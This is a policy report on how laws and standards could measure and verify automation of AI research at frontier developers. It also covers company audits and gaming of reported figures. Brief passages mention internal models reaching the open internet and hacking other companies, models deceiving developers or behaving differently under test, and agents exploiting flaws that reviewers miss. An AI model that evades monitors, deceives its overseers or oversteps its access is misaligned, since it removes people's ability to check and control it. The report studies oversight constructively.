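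An acceleration in AI development would call for quarterly reporting on internal models, but these reports cover catastrophic risk, meaning events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Larkfield could truthfully write every quarter that it had assessed this risk and found it low. Meanwhile, the share of training-code changes that people review could fall from 80% to 30%, as it did in the Larkfield report, and the quarterly summary wouldn't have to mention it.

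According to the law's findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the public and the government need "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" from frontier developers. The law makes reporting mandatory but doesn't standardize it for research automation, because it sets no units, boundaries or baselines.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims. The report identifies the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the open choices. California could therefore get somewhat better information without a new law by encouraging companies to include figures on research automation in their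 frameworks.

So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's accountability provisions as "vague", partly because it doesn't require independent audits, and notes that there is no dedicated regulator. In September 2026 California adopted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. These laws make qualified verifiers easier to find, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one.

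Incident reports are another source of information, due within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They would reveal some failures of self-modifying agents, but only the serious ones. IFP finds that neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies' systems. Much of California's definition of an incident depends on physical injury or catastrophic harm, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

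### New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires safety frameworks that cover internally deployed models, as does California's SB 53. But according to IFP, neither law requires disclosure specific to automated AI research. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to describe their internal models in private periodic reports under both laws.

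New York's law differs most in who runs the system. It sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. A specialized office would be better placed than an emergency-services agency to notice when two companies use the same word for different things, but it would still have to persuade or compel them to use the same units.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

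An audit reveals more when the claims it examines are specific. If Larkfield's framework promised that a person would review 30% of changes to training code, an auditor could sample the records and check whether that happened. If it promised only "appropriate human review", the auditor could confirm that some review took place but would have no number to test. Audits in Illinois may therefore be reliable even when readers can't compare the statements being audited.

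Automated research is supposed to find methods that need less computation, and those methods can take a model out of reach of any law that depends on a computing threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 will take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. That is still above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only an eighth of California's. A company that had already trained a larger model would remain covered, but a newcomer with an equally capable model might not be. The EU can designate models below its threshold, and according to the Assembly's analysis, California's Department of Technology can suggest changes in scope to the Legislature.

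### California's proposals on recursive self-improvement

California may soon ask AI companies directly about research automation. On November 18, 2026, its Government Operations Agency, advised by outside experts, recommended new safety legislation. One aim is transparency into automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to follow state safety standards and undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order them to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

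The announcement doesn't specify a scale for reporting automation. Automation levels would be an obvious candidate, since Anthropic already uses them, and Pistillo and colleagues propose including them in the documents that state and EU rules already require. Without such a scale, "transparency into automated AI R&D" could again leave each company describing its work in its own terms.

The agency wants the state to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". On a strict reading, the cap wouldn't apply to a company where agents choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, as long as a manager approves the final design, because that approval is human input. A rule based on automation levels could apply well before full autonomy, for example when AI leads every task in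 a line of research.

The recommendations aren't law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Legislators introduced several bills on December 7. In *RTFB* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 and that SB 27 is much more aggressive. SB 27 would limit the share of computing that companies use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using new models for AI research.

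SB 27 would restrict research, but the state couldn't enforce it without measurements like those in Larkfield's report. To enforce the delay, officials would need to know when a model was ready and when staff first used it for research, which are close to the dates that define an internal generation. To enforce the computing limit, they would need a fixed boundary between capabilities research and other work. For example, if the limit were 30% and a company used 28% of its computing on projects that were clearly capabilities research and another 10% on projects that might be, its compliance would depend on how it classified that 10%.

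Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would preempt for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress passed it as written, it could conflict with California's new proposals and might also preempt parts of existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

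### Federal duties, past and proposed

The United States briefly required some AI developers to report to the federal government. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over industry, to require reports from companies developing very large models. The usual threshold was 10^26 training operations. Companies had to describe their ongoing and planned training, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself.

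The order covered training before release, the stage where public data are weakest. If a company had reported each planned training run and its start date, officials could have calculated the interval between runs, including those for models that customers never saw. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the information every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. According to the CSET report, the government could still use the Defense Production Act to make companies share information privately.

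Two bills from 2026 would bring back some federal reporting. One is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. According to IFP's summary of its provisions on internal use, developers would have to publish a framework describing how they review risk assessments before deploying a model internally. They would also periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential "summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, stating whether internal use was involved. The bill largely follows California's approach, so it would extend that approach's weakness on units nationwide.

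The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, has the most direct wording on research automation of any regime discussed here. It would require a report on an internal model that, "when unprompted", had shown it could "materially accelerate or automate the research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI, including in ways that could greatly shorten the time needed to develop or deploy more capable systems. That last provision is the closest any of these laws or bills comes to mentioning iteration time.

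But the duty depends on an event, so a company would report that a model had reached a certain ability without having to say how much faster its research became in the following months. "Materially" could mean a 10% gain to one company and a doubling to another. "Unprompted" might also exclude the most common case, since researchers normally tell their agents what to work on. If an engineer asked an agent to halve the length of an experiment and it did, the company might not have to report it.

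Neither bill has become law. Pistillo and colleagues still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal in November. Any bill that hasn't passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### International frameworks and China

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security, governance and safety research, and the OECD publishes their answers.

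The OECD questionnaire is the closest existing model for international public reporting, because companies in different countries answer the same questions. Most of the answers are descriptions, though, and none of the seven sections is devoted to AI research automation. A company can choose whether to mention that agents now design its experiments. The OECD doesn't audit the answers.

International technical standards have the opposite strength. An outside body can audit and certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organization. The standard calls for records of how the company designs and develops its AI systems, what resources they use and what events occur while they run. A company could keep excellent records of agents' edits under this standard, but its certificate would only show outsiders that it had a process. It wouldn't show that the agents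 had made 1,400 proposals or that 90 had passed.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines AI terms, including "continuous learning", in which a system keeps training during use. The definition covers changes to weights but not an agent that rewrites its tools or memory, because the agent's model isn't training.

China's main rules concern services for the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers whose services can influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use an unreleased model to automate its research without having to file anything about it under these measures.

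Chinese standards show that a government can set exact tests for AI developers. A 2024 technical document on generative AI security told providers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and required at least 96% of them to be acceptable. None of the Western laws sets a sample size, a method and a threshold for research automation, as this document does for training data. But the Chinese tests measure whether content is lawful and safe, so they wouldn't help anyone compare the speed of two companies' research.

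### Comparing the regimes

| Regime and status | Architecture search | Self-modification | Iteration time | Internal use | Units | Readers and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code, in force | Final design and reasons for it | Model's role in developing others; source of synthetic data | Training run; release date | Partly; doubtful outside the EU | Wall clock days, hardware days, operations | AI Office; Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
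| California SB 53, in force | No | No | No | Framework and regular risk summaries | None for research | Public framework, confidential summaries; no required audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | No | Framework and periodic reports | None for research | State office; no required audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | No | No | No | Similar approach to California's | None for research | Independent audits from 2028 |
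| US executive order of 2023, revoked | No | Tests for self-copying | Current and planned training | Yes, before release | Operations, as a threshold | Federal government |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | No | No | No | Framework, risk summaries and incidents | None for research | Public framework, confidential reports to Commerce |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, bill | No | Unprompted ability to improve AI | Shortened timelines, as part of an incident | Yes | None | Government |
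| OECD reporting framework, voluntary | No | No | No | If the company mentions it | None | Public; no audit |
| ISO/IEC 42001, voluntary | Internal design records | Internal records | No | If the company includes it | None | Certifier; public sees the certificate |
| China's generative AI rules, in force | No | No | No | Excluded without a public service | For content tests only | Regulators |

Of the regimes in the table, the EU comes closest to covering architecture search because it asks for both the design and the reasons behind it. Adding a question to its form about whether software generated and tested candidate designs would reveal whether developers used automated search, and asking for a few numbers would make that search measurable.

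The EU also comes closest on self-modification, but only through Measure 7.1 and the question about synthetic data, which both concern models that contribute to other models. The edits that the Darwin Gödel Machine made to its own scaffold would barely appear in any of these reports. The rules on planned changes to medical devices, vehicles and high-risk AI are more developed, but they don't cover a research agent inside an AI company.

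Only the EU form has usable units for iteration time, and they cover just one of the five clocks. The AI Incident Reporting Act would come closer to the real concern, that research is getting faster, but it has no units and isn't law.

Overall, the EU comes closest. It has a common form, some defined units and a regulator that can demand evidence. The CSET report warns that written legal requirements can become outdated and make it harder to change what companies share. Because the Act sets general duties and the code supplies the details, the EU could revise its form as research tasks change without rewriting the Act, as long as the new questions stayed within those duties.

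California is a reasonable alternative because an acceleration would appear first in internal models, and SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from those models before any release. Adding five or six numbers to those summaries might reveal an acceleration better than improving the EU form, which describes finished models. But changing California's summaries would probably require new legislation, whereas the EU form already has a place for some of the numbers.

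IFP wants companies to publish figures on research automation but recommends against requiring it by law. It would limit legal mandates to subjects such as risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the documents that describe how models should behave. Companies would then still choose which figures to publish, as they do now, unless the industry agreed on its own standard.

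Two companies could fill in the EU form identically even if they developed their models very differently. Both might report 90 wall clock days, 900,000 hardware days and the same mix of attention layers. But one company's engineers might have chosen the layers by hand and built no other models since its last public one, while the other company used a program to test 900 designs and had agents help build two unreleased models in between. Neither form would include a baseline from the year before, so a reader couldn't tell whether either company had sped up.

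Combining the EU form with California's summaries would help a little, because the second company might mention the unreleased models in its risk assessments. But the documents go to different authorities, which must keep much of the content confidential. A European official could know how long the training run took, and a Californian official could know that agents had worked on it, but neither could connect the two facts.

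## Who could set a global standard, and how could confidential figures be checked?

European and Californian officials each see only part of a developer's research because their laws require different disclosures. A common standard would fix that, but companies have good reasons to worry about who else might read what they disclose. The standard's designers have to separate figures that would help a rival or an attacker from figures that reveal little.

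### What developers could lose

Research direction is probably a developer's most valuable secret. A rival reading Larkfield's report would learn that the company ran two architecture searches and tested 900 designs, which wouldn't help much. If Larkfield also had to publish the search space and the failed designs, the rival could see what kind of layer Larkfield was looking for and skip months of experiments. Larkfield also reports that AI leads every task in 3 of its 40 lines of research. Naming those three lines would show competitors which problems the company had learned to automate.

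Figures on computing can reveal a company's plans. If Larkfield disclosed that it had reserved most of its chips for April, rivals would know when to expect its next big training run, and suppliers would know how badly it needed the chips. Figures for a past quarter reveal less, and waiting six months to publish them would protect most plans. But a delay that long could hide large changes, such as the jump in Anthropic's AI-led research between February and August.

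Security details could help attackers. Larkfield's reviewers missed 8 of 50 planted flaws, and readers need that number to judge its reviews. But a description of the eight flaws would show a hacker, or an AI agent pursuing its own goals, what kind of code the reviewers miss.

Median experiment times, company-wide automation levels and the share of changes that people review are much safer to publish, because a rival can't copy a method from them.

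IFP considers the risks of disclosure manageable. It argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's technical trends, so publishing them wouldn't change who is ahead. It thinks the public interest in figures about a single company's research automation outweighs the commercial harm of disclosing them. It would make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. IFP also points out that companies used to publish far more. OpenAI described the architecture, training recipe and data of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. But language models earned their makers very little in 2020, so secrecy was worth less then.

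### Public reports, confidential reports and industry totals

*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarizes an interview in which METR researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed three ways of handling sensitive figures. She thinks public reporting is likely to be the most useful, because researchers are still working out which indicators matter and will need to argue about them openly. For example, Epoch AI's scores are public, so anyone can recalculate the trend with different dates or models.

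Companies could instead report confidentially to a government agency, much as banks give a central bank private information so that it can judge risks to the financial system. The agency could see search spaces, planned training runs and gaps in monitoring that no company would publish. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret the evidence quickly, or raise an alarm that people would believe. She asks how governments could have imposed measures against COVID-19 if no one else had seen the data.

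Governments can also keep the rules themselves confidential. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outside researchers therefore couldn't judge whether the framework's tests were any good.

A third party could collect each company's figures and publish only the industry-wide total. Cotra expects this to fail because there are so few frontier companies that people could guess which company was responsible for which part of the total.

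Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, use 500 million, 300 million and 100 million GPU-hours on internal agents in one quarter. The third party publishes the total, 900 million. Birch subtracts its own 300 million and learns that the other two used 600 million between them. Cedar then announces its 100 million in a blog post. Birch can now calculate that Alder used exactly 500 million, although Alder never published that figure.

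Statistics offices often withhold a total for a small industry when one or two companies account for most of it, because the total could reveal those companies' confidential figures. In frontier AI, that rule might suppress most of the totals a regulator wants.

An average can also hide the company that matters most. If AI leads 10% of the research at Alder, 10% at Birch and 70% at Cedar, the average is 30%, the same as if AI led 30% at each company. But in the first case, Cedar may be close to automating its research.

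Public and confidential reporting work well together. Companies could publish review rates and experiment times, and report search spaces and monitoring gaps confidentially to the government. Industry totals would add little to these disclosures.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

IFP would limit legal duties to subjects such as risk management and rely on employees and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to encourage companies to publish trend data. This fits its general criteria for early policy, which include imposing little burden if the risks turn out to be small and not creating a new regulator that someone could misuse. But IFP also wants to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, and voluntary reporting can do that, because a company that publishes when its rivals don't gives them information and gets none back.

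In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this a collective action problem. They want frontier companies to standardize their internal monitoring of research automation now, in formats that would allow wider sharing later. The companies could do this through joint voluntary commitments or an information-sharing agreement that a government helps to arrange. Standardizing now would be worthwhile even if the figures stayed private at first, because a regulator that asked for them in 2028 would get a consistent series going back to 2026, with a baseline that nobody could otherwise reconstruct.

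Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, think voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run. They want a task force at the US government's AI standards center to write a minimum standard quickly and improve it over time. Companies would report confidentially to the government, in the documents that state laws already require, or both. Independent or government assessors would check the reports. They argue that governments can't prepare for an emergency inside a company without knowing which decisions people there still make. For example, an emergency plan that relies on a manager to stop a dangerous training run could fail if AI agents approve the runs and no manager is watching.

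The CSET workshop report's warning about strict duties still applies. An official who can now phone a research director and ask how the agents did last week might have to go through the company's lawyers instead. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships where possible. A law could also lock in outdated measures. In 2024, a legislature might well have chosen the share of code that AI writes, which now has little room to rise at Anthropic.

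The risk of outdated metrics is greatest if the law itself lists them. A legislature could instead set the general duty and leave the details to a document that is easier to revise, as the EU does. Companies might still become more guarded when talking to officials. That would be a real loss, but officials can't identify a trend from informal answers unless they ask the same question in the same way every quarter.

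### Who could write the standard?

The center that Pistillo and colleagues have in mind has had three names since 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most sources still use. By October 28, 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was using CAISSI, short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

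The change probably follows from Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA is updating its communications under the order, according to its web page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), which it has since revised. The center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now uses the term for its work on testing, guidelines and standards in *Super intelligence* (2017), a page last modified the day after the order.

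The center's 2025 mandate suits it to writing a standard but not to enforcing one. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the center's job is to be industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* adds that it develops security guidelines with other parts of NIST. The center relies on voluntary agreements and can't order a company to hand over data. But it has experience with shared measures, having worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

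IFP proposes giving the center at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside frontier companies. Even with more money, the center would be an awkward choice to write a global standard, because it belongs to one government, which can rename or redirect it at any time.

The Frontier Model Forum could probably move faster, but its members would be writing the rules for their own reports. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has members around the world, including China. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates under its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. But a new ISO standard usually takes about three years. A sensible plan would have national institutes draft the measures and test them with companies, and ISO adopt the version that works.

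### How greenhouse-gas accounting became a standard

Greenhouse-gas accounting developed in roughly that order. In 1998 an environmental research group and a business association started the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and in 2001 they published a voluntary standard for companies. ISO published a compatible standard in 2006. In 2021 the foundation behind international accounting rules set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which built on several voluntary reporting schemes. The ISSB's 2023 climate standard generally requires companies to measure emissions under the Protocol, and several governments have since made similar rules mandatory.

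Four choices made companies' figures easier to compare:

- **A common unit.** Companies convert every gas into tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. A ton of methane counts as roughly 28 tons of carbon dioxide, so a leak of 10 tons counts as 280.
- **A stated boundary.** If a company runs a plant that emits 100,000 tons but owns only 40% of it, the company can report 40,000 tons by ownership or 100,000 by control. It has to say which method it uses and apply it throughout.
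- **Separate categories.** Companies list emissions from their own fuel, from the energy they buy and from the rest of their supply chain separately, because one company's emissions from fuel can also be part of another's supply chain.
- **A base year that companies recalculate.** If a company buys a large factory, it adds the factory's past emissions to its base year, so the purchase doesn't look like a sudden rise.

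An AI standard could borrow everything except the unit of measurement. For example, if Larkfield bought a 100-person laboratory, it could recalculate its 2025 figures to include the laboratory's research. It could also recalculate them after changing a test, to prevent the false appearance of acceleration that an unannounced change of method can create.

The analogy with greenhouse gas reporting fails because research automation has no common unit, and no conversion factor can turn an agent's edit and a two-day experiment into the same quantity. A company can also calculate much of its emissions from fuel and electricity bills issued by outside suppliers, whereas most evidence of research automation comes from the developer's own systems. The timescale is also far too long, since the ISSB's climate standard came 22 years after the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's first edition and research automation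 can change greatly in a few months.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has taken a more direct approach by building on existing company reports. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, adds an "AI dimension" to three sets of rules: the ISSB's, the European Union's and the Global Reporting Initiative's. None of the three has a separate standard on AI.

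The draft leaves the choice of metrics to each company and doesn't create a new standard. Partnership on AI says that metrics for AI's risks and impacts are at an early stage and that many of these effects don't suit numerical measurement. Companies would disclose only "material" information, such as facts that could affect an investor's decision. Larkfield might decide that investors cared about the cost of its agents but not about how many code changes people review. Two developers could therefore follow the draft and publish figures that can't be compared. For research automation, the draft is mainly useful because it will give companies an established place to publish the figures once a standard for them exists.

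### What an auditor could compare

An auditor has to check that a company's figures match its records and that nothing is missing. Omissions are harder to find. If Larkfield reports two architecture searches, an auditor who starts from the report can confirm that both took place. To discover an unreported third, the auditor has to start from the cluster logs, which list the jobs that ran on the company's chips, and check whether the report covers a random sample of those jobs.

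| Record | What it could confirm | What it misses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster logs | GPU-hours, number of experiments, start and finish times | Why someone ran a job, and work on computers outside the cluster | Label capabilities research as safety work, or run it elsewhere |
| Code history | Who or what made each change, when, and who approved it | Whether the approver read it, and agents' memory files stored elsewhere | Bundle many edits into one, or approve changes unread |
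| Payroll | Number of staff in each team | Contractors, and what people actually do | Move staff to another team or a subsidiary |
| Staff surveys | How people use AI and make decisions | Effects that people misjudge, such as their own speed | Choose who answers, or reword the questions |

Records from other companies are especially useful. Larkfield reports 200 million GPU-hours for the quarter. If invoices from chip suppliers and cloud companies show that it had 120,000 GPUs of the same type, those GPUs could have supplied about 263 million GPU-hours, since a quarter has about 2,190 hours. Repairs and idle time will explain some of the 63 million difference, and the auditor should ask about the rest.

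Auditors need a lot of access to do this. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for frontier AI audits, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). As Bodkin and colleagues describe the proposal, outside auditors at AAL-2 and above would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how the company works in practice. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the staff. An evaluator could therefore meet AEF-1 and still be unable to check most of the records in the table.

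Even complete records can't show whether anyone understands the research, so Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits". Auditors embedded in the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe. They study its code and history without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice. As in an oral examination for a doctorate, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

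At least one person has to be able to explain each important aspect, though nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. If the team fails, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

The auditors don't need to examine everything. If a fraction f of the work would fail and they choose n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

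1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. An auditor could also use it to decide how many entries in a disclosure report to check.

Teams might cram before the meeting, so the auditors ask unplanned follow-up questions and look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work is put on hold as though it had failed. Bodkin and colleagues also say that failing an audit shouldn't lead to discipline or a bad performance review, which gives staff less reason to bluff. The company could publish a redacted version of the findings.

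### Gaming the figures

Companies will have more reason to manipulate a figure once it has consequences. Suppose a law limits AI-led research to 30% of tasks, and AI leads 40 of a company's 100 tasks. The company could split each of the other 60 tasks in two. AI would then lead 40 of 160 tasks, or 25%, and the company would comply without changing any of its work.

A fixed task list would prevent this. Reporting the share of hours as well as the share of tasks would also prevent it, because splitting a task doesn't change how long it takes. Human review also needs a second measure, such as the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss, because a company could raise its review rate by telling staff to skim.

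Pistillo and colleagues point out that clinical laboratories already face a similar check. They must analyze samples whose correct results they don't know, alongside patient samples, or risk sanctions. Such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

### Agreeing on measures across borders

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP notes that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims that full automation is close and dangerous, and that the request could cover many different policies. But any agreement to slow down at a certain point needs a way to tell when a company has reached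 that point.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that one possible trigger for governments to rethink their plans is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Suppose two companies agree to slow down at that point, and at both, AI leads 55% of the tasks but only 29% of the hours, because it leads the shorter tasks. If one company counts tasks and the other counts hours, only the first will slow down, and each could honestly accuse the other of misreading the agreement.

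National AI institutes are well placed to settle such definitions because they have technical staff and already test models. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. IFP wants the network's members to work on common guidelines and checking methods with non-member countries that have similar institutes, including China, before larger international bodies take them up. The institutes could start by each trying the same form with one developer in their own country, then comparing where the companies interpreted it differently.

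There is some precedent for China's participation. Chinese and American companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. IFP recommended that the US and Chinese governments use a dialogue on AI risk planned for September 2026 to develop common guidelines for automated research and discuss how to check compliance.

Yet the same IFP report recommends tighter controls on chip exports to China and more American spying on Chinese AI companies. A Chinese developer could reasonably fear that US officials would use its computing figures to enforce those controls. According to IFP, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. A report of GPU-hours by chip type would show whether that was true. China may therefore find it easier to agree to disclose automation levels, review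 rates and experiment times, which don't reveal what chips a company has.

Those figures are also the hardest to check from outside. IFP describes devices that would monitor a data center's power use to infer what kind of work it was doing, and spot checks that would rerun a small sample of computations. Neither would show whether a person or an agent had chosen an experiment. An AI inspector might be able to tell from a company's confidential records, if both sides trusted it. It would report only whether the company had kept the agreement, then erase its own memory.

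None of this technology is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it. To find its weaknesses early, IFP proposes a contest in which teams with small computer clusters make mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.
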